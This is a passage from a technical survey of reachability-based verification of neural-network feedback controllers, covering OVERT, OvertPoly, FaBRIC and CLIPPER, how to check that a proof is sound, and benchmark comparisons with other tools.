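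One such region rarely covers the whole initial set, so Sidrane and Tumova also give a method for checking whether a polytope lies inside a union of polytopes. The union can include backward sets for different numbers of steps, which allows some initial states to reach the goal earlier than others. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) also computes inner sets for nonlinear plants. It represents the network as a union of constrained zonotopes and uses the inner sets to construct control sequences that reach the goal.

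If each inner set becomes the goal for the preceding step, errors compound and the sets tend to shrink, whereas in forward analysis they tend to grow. For the linearised pendulum, the true set of predecessors grows in area by 59 per cent with each backward step. But if the user keeps only a box inside it each time, a weighted sum of the box's two radii falls by at least 6 per cent per step. Slack in the enclosure shrinks the box further, and the box may eventually vanish.

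### How FaBRIC finds inner sets

FaBRIC looks for the largest box inside the outer set whose forward reachable set lies entirely within the goal. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which appeared two months before FaBRIC, already poses this problem. Akinwande and colleagues offer three ways to solve it:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate scale factor for each variable, and runs a forward query to test each size.
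- CRISP samples points throughout the outer box and keeps those that certainly reach the goal. It then finds a large box inside the convex hull of these points.
- CLEAN keeps the points that fail and finds a large box that contains none of them. It can handle sets with holes, but excluding each failed point requires binary variables.

Samples don't cover the states between them, so the boxes from CRISP and CLEAN are only candidates, and a forward query over the whole box must confirm each one. If the check fails, the algorithm samples again inside that box, for up to ten rounds. To keep the optimisation simple, Akinwande and colleagues maximise the sum of the box's radii instead of its volume. This can favour a long, thin box over a compact one with a larger volume.

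The next table compares the methods over five backward steps, again with medium-sized controllers.

| Benchmark | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33 s, volume 0.000635 | 7 s, volume 0.0000185 | 9 s, volume 0.000382 | 7 s, volume 0.0000024 |
| Unicycle | 1,524 s, no set | 126 s, volume 0.0059 | 117 s, volume 0.0343 | 36 s, volume 0.0147 |
| Aircraft | failed | 18,528 s, volume 0.00013 | 5,724 s, volume 0.00067 | 14,280 s, volume 0.00045 |

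BURNS found the largest set on TORA but no usable set on the harder benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues had reimplemented BURNS from its paper, and their version sampled the whole domain to find starting points. In six dimensions, even 50 million samples were too sparse. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer set, which is much smaller. CRISP was the most consistent of the new methods, although it took more than an hour and a half on the aircraft.

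### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target, with F + B = T. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it checks that the forward set at step F lies inside the inner backward set. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, it checks two conditions:

- None of the forward sets up to step F contains an unsafe state.
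- The forward set at step F does not meet any of the outer backward sets for 0 to B steps.

The second condition covers the rest of the horizon, because a trajectory that became unsafe j steps after step F would have to be in the j-step backward set at step F.

A backward step usually takes longer than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues assign at least three quarters of the horizon to forward analysis. They use 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for the aircraft. The times below are for medium-sized controllers.

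| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone, both properties | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | FaBRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Aircraft | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |

One forward run checks both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs an inner set for one and an outer set for the other. For both properties together, it was about twice as fast on the unicycle but took almost twice as long on the aircraft. The two FaBRIC runs divide the horizon the same way, so sharing their forward steps should reduce the total time. When checking only that the system avoids unsafe states, FaBRIC was faster on both benchmarks. On TORA, forward analysis was so fast that the backward steps only added time.

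The unicycle result is surprising because FaBRIC replaces only three of the 50 forward steps. FaBRIC's 47 forward steps took at most 260 seconds, so the last three apparently added about 900 seconds to the forward-only run. This is probably because FaBRIC shortens the final symbolic query from ten steps to seven. If so, much of the gain may come from the shorter query rather than from working backwards. Comparing FaBRIC with a forward run that also restarts from a box at step 47 would separate the two effects.

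## Checking that a proof is sound

A reported UNSAT can be wrong even when the logic of the enclosure is correct, because software builds the bounds and solves the query in finite-precision arithmetic. A reviewer should look mainly for mistakes that remove true trajectories from the query, since these can produce a false proof, whereas mistakes that add trajectories can only cause a false alarm.

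### Bounds

If the code that builds the bounds missed the inflection point at 0 and treated the sine as concave on [−1, 1], its one-segment lower bound would be the secant through the endpoints. This secant is above the sine by up to 0.060 on the negative side, and OVERT's outward shift of ε = 0.01 would not be enough to correct that error. Misplacing the inflection point does much less harm. If the code puts it at −w instead of 0, the first tangent of the upper bound falls below the sine by about ⅔w³, so a shift of 0.01 is enough for any w up to about 0.24.

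An ordinary root finder starts from a guess and can miss a root. Certified interval root finding instead computes a range for the second derivative over a whole interval. If that range excludes zero, the interval contains no inflection point. Otherwise the method splits the interval and repeats the test until only tiny intervals remain. Akinwande and colleagues use the Julia package IntervalRootfinding.jl for this.

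The ε margin is meant to absorb rounding error. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so the rounding error in a sine is near 10⁻¹⁶, and a margin of 0.01 is far larger than necessary. But a fixed margin can be useless for very large values. Near e⁴⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 32 apart, so adding 0.01 to one of them gives the same number after rounding.

Copying coefficients with too few digits is a more likely mistake. Sidrane and colleagues print an upper bound on tanh to three decimals with no margin. At π/2 the bound is 0.917 but tanh is 0.91715, so a query built from the printed formula would exclude the true value.

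Checking the bounds independently takes little work. The sine is concave on [1, 1.2], so the lower line from the first pendulum example is valid if it is no higher than the sine at both ends. The line is 0.8414 at 1, where the sine is 0.84147, and 0.93196 at 1.2, where the sine is 0.93204, so it is valid. The upper line is valid if it is nowhere below the true tangent at 1.1, and it lies about 0.00009 above that tangent.

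A check that makes no assumption about curvature also catches missed inflection points. It divides the domain into intervals of width w and calculates U(θ) − sin θ at each midpoint. The slopes of U and sin θ both lie between −1 and 1, so this difference changes by at most w between the midpoint and either end. A difference of at least w at the midpoint proves the inequality on the whole interval. If U exceeds sin θ by at least 0.01 everywhere, 158 intervals are enough to cover [0, π/2]. Without a margin, the check would fail wherever the bound touches the curve, however small the intervals.

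### Domains

A valid bound can fail outside its interval. Suppose someone reuses the enclosure for [1, 1.2] at the second step. A pendulum at θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.2 moves to θ = 1.22, where the extended lower line gives 0.9410, which is above the sine's value of 0.9391. In a convex-combination encoding, no weights produce θ = 1.22, so the solver discards the trajectory without a warning. One sign of this is a computed range that ends exactly at the edge of an enclosure's domain.

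OVERT's one-step boxes prevent such failures if the tool computes each box without limiting the next state in advance. The limits l and h on a neuron's input need the same care, because the ReLU encoding excludes any input outside them.

Logarithms add a stricter requirement because their arguments must be positive. OVERT's change of variables keeps each argument at or above ξ, but only over the assumed range. The car's initial speed range is 0.01 wide, so with ξ = 0.01, a speed just 0.0001 below the range makes the argument zero. The lower bound on the logarithm fails as soon as the argument drops below ξ, because the secant used as the bound is above the curve there. The tool should round every range outwards and reject any logarithm whose argument might not be positive.

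Division by an interval that contains zero can produce a wrong bound without an error message. If y runs from −1 to 1, a tool that evaluates 1/y only at the endpoints would bound it between −1 and 1, although 1/y is 10 at y = 0.1. A tool can prevent this by requiring the divisor's whole enclosure to exclude zero, splitting the domain if necessary.

Two quick tests catch many of these mistakes. The first is to remove the unsafe condition and solve again. If the answer is still UNSAT, the constraints contradict each other, and the original answer doesn't show that the system is safe. The second is to insert simulated trajectories into the query, with v(t) = sin θ(t), and confirm that they satisfy every constraint. This test would also expose an encoding error such as the misprinted output limits in OvertPoly's compact formula.

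Plotting simulations over the computed boxes can also reveal an unsound result. When Sidrane and colleagues ran the reachability tool NNV on the pendulum, its sets for steps 21 to 25 no longer contained the true states. They suspect numerical errors, since the sets had grown to widths of about a million.

### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers accept slightly inexact solutions. According to Gurobi's manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a solution may by default violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and a binary variable may differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵. Accepting extra solutions is safe when the proof depends on the solver finding none. But the solver does not search for every solution within the tolerances, so it can report a problem near the boundary, such as one with the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, as either feasible or infeasible.

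The main danger is that a solver falsely reports infeasibility. Gurobi demonstrates this by rescaling the variables of a solvable linear program. With random factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still finds the optimum but issues warnings. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stops almost immediately and reports "infeasible or unbounded". A verification tool that translated this status into UNSAT would wrongly report a proof.

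Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured how often such errors occur. They ran a basic version of the open-source solver SCIP and used exact arithmetic to check its decision at every leaf (a point where it stopped branching). Only two of 57 easy problems had any wrong decisions, compared with about half of 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty. A single wrong decision among 7,414 leaves led SCIP to declare one of the difficult problems infeasible although it has a solution. Tightening the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹ removed many errors but lengthened the search and made one result impossible to verify.

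Oversized big-M constants make the integrality tolerance matter more. If a ReLU's big-M constant h is 10⁶, the solver can accept a binary variable of 0.0000099999 as zero, which lets an inactive neuron output almost 10. With h = 2.451, the output is at most 0.000025. The extra output mostly causes spurious counterexamples, but widely differing coefficients can also make the solver wrongly report that the problem is infeasible.

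Gurobi recommends coefficients that span at most six orders of magnitude, preferably between 10⁻³ and 10⁶. The friction coefficient in the cruise control model, 0.00002, is too small by this standard. Measuring the squared speed in thousands raises it to 0.02.

Enlarging the unsafe set slightly is another safeguard. If the pendulum query is still UNSAT with θ(n) ≤ −0.2157 instead of θ(n) ≤ −0.2167, small constraint violations are unlikely to explain that result. A reviewer should also record which solver ran, since SISL's public code works with more than one.

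### Reading box limits from the dual bound

When a solver minimises θ, it tracks the best solution found and a *dual bound*, a value that no solution can be below. The true minimum lies between them, so the enclosed system may reach angles smaller than the one in the best solution, but none below the dual bound. Sidrane and colleagues therefore use dual bounds for the sides of each box.

Using the best solution found instead of the dual bound can change the verdict. Suppose a query stops early, as temporal refinement allows, when the best solution has θ = −0.20 and the dual bound is −0.30. The best solution is within the pendulum's limit of −0.2167, but the dual bound is not, so the query has not proved that the pendulum respects the limit. A box that ended at −0.20 could also leave out true states, and the next enclosure might then cover too small a domain.

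The dual bound is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic. A dual solution assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and the weighted sum of the constraints gives the bound. With rounded multipliers, the coefficients in this sum may not exactly match those in the objective. *Safe bounding* calculates the difference for each variable and adjusts the bound for the worst effect that difference could have over the variable's range. A difference of 10⁻⁹ on a variable between −5 and 5 loosens the bound by 5 × 10⁻⁹.

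Hoen and Gleixner used floating-point methods such as safe bounding to confirm about 94 per cent of the leaves in their easy problems and 99.7 per cent in the difficult ones. Safe bounding needs finite ranges, which a closed-loop query can supply from its boxes and neuron limits.

### Certificates and exact arithmetic

A solver can also export a *certificate* that a much simpler program checks. For an infeasible linear program, the certificate is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest with no torque and an angle between 1 and 1.2, and the query asks whether ω can reach 0.19 after one step. The relevant constraints are

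ω(1) = 0.2v, v ≤ 0.8913 + 0.4536(θ − 1.1), θ ≤ 1.2, ω(1) ≥ 0.19

Adding 0.2 times the second constraint and 0.09072 times the third to the first gives ω(1) ≤ 0.187332, which contradicts the fourth. The checker only has to repeat this sum with exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) works through similar examples for small networks.

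*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that with ReLUs, the certificate becomes a tree that records each case split and has a list of multipliers at every leaf. Marabou can produce such proofs, but its checker is part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for checkers that are provably sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples, revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including a 2023 version of Marabou.

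*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a mode that solves MILPs with rational coefficients exactly. It can write a certificate for independent checkers, one of which has been formally proved correct. The certificate covers only the problem that remains after *presolving*, the simplification that precedes the search. Turning presolving off should close this gap but may slow the search. The exact mode was about ten times slower than ordinary SCIP and solved 161 benchmark runs within two hours, while ordinary SCIP solved 342.

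Certificates can also be large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) split a single mathematical problem into 38 parts, and the certificates took up 14 GB. These certificates did not prove that the parts covered the whole problem.

All of these certificates start from linear constraints, so they can show that the enclosed query has no solution but not that L and U enclose the sine. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) offers a suitable template, although it deals with simplified networks. It combines a proof about the simplified network with a proof that the simplification over-approximates the original.

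For the pendulum, the second proof would consist of the inequalities for L and U on every domain. Those domains come from solver results, so they need certificates too. Using one-step boxes and a feasibility query at each of the 25 steps would require 96 certificates for the sides of the boxes and 25 for the safety queries.

Proof assistants could join these pieces. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in the proof assistant Lean and checks external certificates against those definitions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) supports proofs about whole systems. However, its version for the prover Imandra takes externally verified network properties as axioms, so the result still depends on the verifier being correct. No published tool seems to certify the controller, the nonlinear bounds and the unrolled loop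 together.

### From the discrete plant to the real pendulum

Even a fully certified proof applies only to the Euler-discretised pendulum. Sidrane and colleagues stress that discrete and continuous problems are not directly comparable. One can extend the proof to the continuous equation by bounding the discretisation error of each step and adding that bound to the query.

Suppose the controller reads the state every 0.1 time units and holds the torque constant in between. By Taylor's theorem, the true state satisfies

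θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t) + d₁, with |d₁| ≤ 0.005A

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 sin θ(t) + 8 u(t)) + d₂, with |d₂| ≤ 0.01Ω

A and Ω are the largest values of |θ″| and |ω| during the step. The first remainder is ½ × 0.1² × θ″. The second contains the third derivative of θ, which is 2ω cos θ because the torque is constant.

The bounds A and Ω must hold throughout the step, not just at its ends. For the linear controller u = −0.625θ − 0.5ω and the benchmark's initial set, the torque term 8u lies between −6.8 and −5. Since 2 sin θ is never below −2, θ″ is at least −8.8 and the angle stays above 0.9 during the step. So 2 sin θ is at least 1.56, which raises the lower bound on θ″ to −5.24. The same reasoning shows that ω stays between −0.45 and 0.2. The errors are therefore at most 0.0262 in the angle and 0.0045 in the velocity.

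In the query, d₁ and d₂ are continuous variables with these limits and need no binary variables. OvertPoly already allows such disturbances, but its update multiplies them by the time step, so the limits to enter are 0.262 and 0.045. The user should recalculate the limits from the box at each step.

The Euler error in the angle is too large to ignore. If d₁ were 0.0262 in the same direction at all 25 steps, the final angle in the linearised loop would shift by about 0.32, more than the distance from upright to the safety limit. The real shift should be smaller because θ″ shrinks as the pendulum settles.

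A better remedy is to include the next Taylor term in the update for the angle:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t) + 0.005 (2 sin θ(t) + 8 u(t)) + d₁

The query already has variables for sin θ and u, so the new term is linear and needs no extra segments. The limit on d₁ falls to 0.1³ × 2Ω/6, or 0.00015.

| One-step error from the initial set | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Sine enclosure, one segment, Euler update | 0 | less than 0.001 |
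| Time discretisation, Euler update | up to 0.0262 | up to 0.0045 |
| Time discretisation, extra term for the angle | up to 0.00015 | up to 0.0045 |

The pendulum could also cross the safety limit and return between two samples. By the M h²/8 law, its angle stays within 0.00125A of the straight line between the sampled angles, so for A = 5.24 it can fall at most 0.0066 below the lower one. To rule out a crossing between samples, the proof must show that every sampled angle is at least −0.2167 + 0.00125A. A delay in the controller would need its own error term.

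### Replaying a SAT answer

A SAT answer counts as a violation only if a replay on the true system reproduces it. The replay uses the actual network and the original equations, not the solver's values for v, d₁ and d₂. For a claim about the continuous pendulum, the replay needs a differential-equation solver with a known error bound.

The replay must start in the original initial set. If the query restarted from a box at step 10, its first state may be one the true system never reaches. The solver's tolerances may also put the state slightly outside the initial set, and the reviewer should then move it inside before the run. A safe replay leaves the query undecided, because another initial state could still fail.

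The annual competition for neural network verifiers tightened its rules for replaying counterexamples in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that relaxing the constraints can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one. The organisers now check inputs with no tolerance and run each network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output satisfies the constraints only to within 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it does not count as evidence against a tool that answered UNSAT. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

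### Checklist for a reviewer

1. Has a separate program checked every bound over its whole domain, using the exact coefficients in the query?
2. Does each domain contain all states reachable at that step, and do the neuron limits hold there?
3. Are all arguments of logarithms positive, and do all divisors exclude zero?
4. Is the query SAT without the unsafe condition, and do simulated trajectories satisfy its constraints?
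5. Did the solver report "infeasible", and not a time limit or "infeasible or unbounded"? Which solver, version and tolerances produced the result?
6. Do all box limits come from dual bounds, with an allowance for rounding?
7. Is there a certificate? If not, does UNSAT survive a tighter tolerance and a slightly larger unsafe set?
8. Does the claim concern the discrete or the continuous plant? If continuous, does the proof include the discretisation error and the time between samples?
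9. Has someone replayed each reported violation from the original initial set?

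## Measured performance and competing methods

When Sidrane and colleagues introduced OVERT, they compared it with dReal and NNV. dReal is a general solver for nonlinear constraints over the real numbers, and it needs no enclosure because it accepts sines directly. NNV computes reachable sets of neural networks and closed loops as collections of polytopes.

| Benchmark | OVERT, feasibility queries | OVERT, reachable sets | dReal | NNV |
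|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 hidden neurons, 25 steps | 77 s | 99 s | no answer in 12 hours | 483 s, too loose |
| TORA, 75 hidden neurons, 15 steps | 79 s | 232 s | 12,655 s | no answer in 12 hours |

OVERT proved both properties. dReal proved one of them but took 160 times as long as OVERT's feasibility queries. NNV's boxes for the first 20 pendulum steps were up to 1,000 to 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step, because a ReLU can split a set in two.

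Neither dReal nor NNV was built for this task, so Sidrane and colleagues wrote a translator for dReal and added discrete-time support to NNV, which at the time handled only continuous-time plants. They did not split the initial set for either OVERT or NNV, although splitting helps both. The results are good evidence that a general nonlinear solver handles ReLUs poorly, but weaker evidence of what NNV's own developers could have achieved with it.

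### OvertPoly against OVERT and CORA

Akinwande and colleagues later compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify and CORA, a reachability tool that uses curved sets instead of integer programs. The volumes are for the final reachable set.

| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s, volume 0.0527 | 0.7 s, volume 0.0524 | 0.7 s, volume 1.84 |
| Cruise control | 12.3 s, volume 0.0134 | 110.9 s, volume 0.0132 | 4.8 s, volume 684,000 |
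| TORA | 562 s, volume 0.666 | 984 s, volume 0.643 | not proved, volume 603 |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s, volume 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, volume 0.0000098 | crashed |

OvertPoly was about nine times as fast as OVERTVerify on cruise control and four times as fast on the unicycle. Its unicycle set had 59 per cent more volume, which in four dimensions makes each side only about 12 per cent longer. CORA proved the cruise control property despite its enormous set because the property involves only three of the six state variables.

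OvertPoly's speed advantage over OVERTVerify depends on the plant. With the retrained TORA controllers, the two tools were about equally fast, probably because the plant has only one nonlinear term. With the retrained unicycle controllers, where the plant contains products, OvertPoly was four to seven times as fast, but its sets had 1.3 to 2.3 times the volume of OVERTVerify's.

The CORA results are less reliable. In the later CLIPPER experiments, CORA certified TORA in 2.0 seconds and the unicycle in 13.3, but took 60.4 seconds on cruise control, up from 4.8. Those runs used a 2026 version of CORA, its built-in splitting of the initial set, and mostly the settings from its competition scripts. Akinwande and colleagues do not explain why the results changed, but the failures in the table probably stem more from CORA's version and settings than from the limits of its method.

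### From integer programs to bound propagation

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces the MILP solver with *linear bound propagation*, a standard technique for verifying neural networks on their own. It gives every nonlinear operation one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, then substitutes these bounds into one another until the quantity of interest is bounded by linear functions of the initial state. The signs of a linear function's coefficients determine which corners of a box give its minimum and maximum, so no solver is needed.

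Take the pendulum at rest with no torque and a starting angle θ between 1 and 1.2, and suppose the question is how large ω(1) − 0.1θ can be. Substituting the one-segment upper bound on the sine into ω(1) = 0.2 sin θ gives

ω(1) − 0.1θ ≤ 0.2 (0.8913 + 0.4536 (θ − 1.1)) − 0.1θ ≈ 0.0785 − 0.0093θ

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.0692 at θ = 1, compared with a true maximum of 0.0685. Separate intervals for ω(1) and θ would give 0.0873, because they combine the highest velocity with the lowest angle. Substitution, like a symbolic query, keeps the relation between the two variables, and it can continue through many time steps.

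Bound propagation also encloses the output y of each controller neuron between two lines. For a ReLU neuron whose input z can be negative or positive, the upper line is the upper edge of the triangle in the big-M relaxation, and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. A MILP relaxation keeps both lower edges of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, whereas bound propagation has to choose one lower line. It can tune α by gradient steps to suit the property being verified.

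This loses the exactness of the MILP encoding but greatly reduces computation. One pass through the system consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many subproblems at once. The method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh. OVERT can enclose these functions with line segments too, and Sidrane and colleagues obtained tight sets this way for a pendulum controller with 25 tanh neurons. However, they do not expect OVERT to scale as well with smooth activations as it does with ReLU networks.

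### CLIPPER's relaxation

OvertPoly's enclosures have many pieces, so they do not fit directly into bound propagation. Akinwande and colleagues reduce each enclosure to one linear function per side. Let P be the set of grid points, with the lower value L(p) and the upper value U(p) at each point p. For any slopes a_L and a_U, with one entry per variable, the relaxed bounds are

a_L · x + b_L ≤ f(x) ≤ a_U · x + b_U

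b_L = min (L(p) − a_L · p) and b_U = max (U(p) − a_U · p), over all p in P

The choice of b_L puts the lower plane at or below L at every grid point. Between grid points, L and the plane are weighted averages of their values at the corners of a simplex, with the same weights, so the plane stays at or below L there too. The upper bound works the same way. The bounds are therefore valid for any slopes, and stopping the optimiser early can only make them looser.

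Without the outward shift, OVERT's upper bound on the sine over [0, π/2] joins the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (π/2, 1). A slope of 0 gives b_U = 1 and the bound v ≤ 1, while a slope of 1 gives b_U = 0 and the bound v ≤ θ. The first bound gives the exact maximum of v, which is 1, whereas the second allows 1.571. For v − θ, the second is better because it gives a maximum of 0 instead of 1. A MILP can impose both inequalities, but bound propagation must use a single line for each quantity it bounds.

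Splitting the domain restores the lost tightness. If CLIPPER splits the angle at θ = 1, the original bound is straight on each half, so the relaxed bound can match it exactly. The whole search proceeds as follows:

1. Take concrete steps over the horizon to find a box for every time step, and relax the enclosures over those boxes.
2. Propagate the linear bounds and compare the result with the property.
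3. If the bounds prove the property for this subproblem, discard the subproblem. If a true counterexample turns up, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the range of a state variable or the input range of a neuron, and repeat for both halves.

CLIPPER calculates how strongly each candidate split influences the bound on the property and chooses the one with the largest gradient. It moves the split to a nearby grid value where possible. If the split falls between two grid values, each half uses an enclosure that extends to the next grid value, so the two enclosures overlap.

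A state in the middle of the horizon may also be split. The enclosures for later steps must then be rebuilt for each half, because the bounds from one half hold only for trajectories that pass through it. The property is proved when it is shown to hold for every half.

### What the splits and the relaxation contribute

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the competition benchmarks. On the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons could switch during the first pass, and most of the looseness came from the plant. This is compatible with Sidrane and colleagues' finding that the network dominates solving time, because each neuron in an exact encoding adds to that time, whereas in CLIPPER a neuron that cannot switch adds no looseness.

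In Akinwande and colleagues' unicycle test at step 15, bounding the cosine and the product separately with OVERT gave a tighter set than the composed grid enclosure but took seven times as long. With the bound-propagation library's standard linear bounds instead, the set had a volume of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ and took 88.0 seconds to compute, compared with 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ and 88.3 seconds with OVERT's bounds.

These two results are almost identical, so the extra looseness of the grid enclosure comes from composing the terms. OVERT's breakpoint placement did not improve on ordinary linear bounds here, probably because each side ended up with only one line.

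A second experiment tested whether splitting states in the middle of the horizon is better than splitting only the initial set, the usual choice for networks on their own. Both versions created 96 subproblems.

| Benchmark | Splits at any step | Splits of the initial set only |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 107.9 s, volume 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1 s, volume 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,619 s, volume 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s, volume 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

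With the same number of subproblems, splitting at any step gave volumes 27 and 40 per cent smaller than splitting the initial set, or about 8 per cent shorter on each side in both cases. It also took 15 to 25 per cent longer, so the difference would have been smaller if both methods had been given equal time.

### Twelve competition benchmarks

The broadest comparison uses 12 instances from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition between verification tools (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Akinwande and colleagues converted the continuous-time plants to discrete time with Euler's method and ran CLIPPER against five other tools. immrax computes with intervals, and CROWN-Reach combines polynomials for the plant with linear bounds for the network. Times are in seconds. A dash means the tool failed or its sets were too loose, "n/s" means the tool does not support the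 instance, and an asterisk marks a property that is false.

| Instance | States | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111 | 10.0 | – | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | – | 2.0 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 0.3 | n/s | n/s | 12.7 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 0.1 | n/s | n/s | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | – | – | 13.3 |
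| Pendulum* | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 14.6 | n/s | n/s | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | n/s | n/s | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | n/s | n/s | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | n/s | n/s | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | n/s | n/s | – | – | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | n/s | n/s | – | – | 7.4 |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each. These totals include instances with false properties, four in all, for which a tool only had to compute a reachable set. If only proofs are counted, CLIPPER's lead over CORA narrows to six against five, while immrax, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify have three each and CROWN-Reach has one.

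CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,400 times as fast as the two MILP tools on the instances those tools support. Part of that advantage comes from hardware, since CLIPPER used a GPU and the MILP solver ran on a CPU. The MILP tools' times match those in the OvertPoly paper to within a second, so they were probably taken from there.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation instances. It also had the smallest final set on six instances, against CLIPPER's two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's boxes. In these models the set of positions rotates as the vehicle turns, and enclosing it in upright boxes causes wrapping. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. CORA failed on the airplane and attitude control, which have 12 and 6 states. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that its representation becomes too computationally demanding as the number of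 states and neurons grows.

The CLIPPER paper lists a time step of 1 for TORA 1, which must be a mistake. With Euler's method and that step, the cart's position after three steps is below −2.3 from every initial state, whatever the controller does, but the property requires it to stay above −2. The tools presumably used a step of 0.1, as in the OvertPoly paper.

All these measurements come from CLIPPER's developers, who took some care to make the comparison fair. They checked each competing tool's settings against its competition scripts, reran CORA when its settings differed, and gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's heading that CLIPPER uses. CROWN-Reach had no discrete-time mode, so they changed its source code. Its poor results may therefore be weak evidence about its performance in continuous time.

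The controller can matter more than the choice of tool. The two navigation instances have the same plant and network architecture, but developers trained the second controller to withstand small input disturbances. This training made verification 8 times as fast for CLIPPER and 36 times as fast for CORA. Sidrane and colleagues verified a small TORA controller much faster after retraining it with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

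None of these controllers is large. To test a larger one, Akinwande and colleagues used an emergency braking system whose controller processes generated camera images. Earlier work had divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER and a simple argument about braking distances together settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752. Because the plant is linear, the test involves no enclosure error and measures how well bound propagation handles the network.

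*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) presents the competition's next results. Its authors include developers of CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach, but no one who wrote the OVERT, OvertPoly or CLIPPER papers. The competition covers continuous and hybrid plants, so its rankings do not apply directly to the discrete-time problems in the table.

### How the rivals represent a nonlinear plant

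The tools differ in how they bound the plant, how they treat the network, and what they carry from one time step to the next.

| Method | Nonlinear terms of the plant | Controller | Set carried between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT, OvertPoly | Piecewise-linear enclosure | Exact for ReLU | Box, except within a symbolic query |
| CLIPPER | One linear bound per side | Linear bounds | Box, except within a symbolic pass |
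| CROWN-Reach | Taylor model | Linear bounds | Taylor model |
| CORA | Linear or polynomial approximation with an error term | Curved enclosure of the outputs | Polynomial zonotope |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Piecewise-linear approximation, thickened | Exact for ReLU | Union of polytopes |
| immrax | Intervals | Linear bounds | Box |

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. For the sine on [1, 1.2], the second-order polynomial around 1.1 has an error of at most 0.00009 in either direction. The total gap is 0.00018, about 26 times smaller than that of the one-segment enclosure, and there are no segments to choose between. But the error grows with the cube of the distance from the centre. On [0, π/2], the same kind of polynomial has an error bound of 0.081, while two-segment minimax bounds achieve 0.049. Taylor models therefore suit smooth plants with small reachable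 sets. They need a lot of computation in many dimensions, since a cubic polynomial in 12 variables can have 455 terms.

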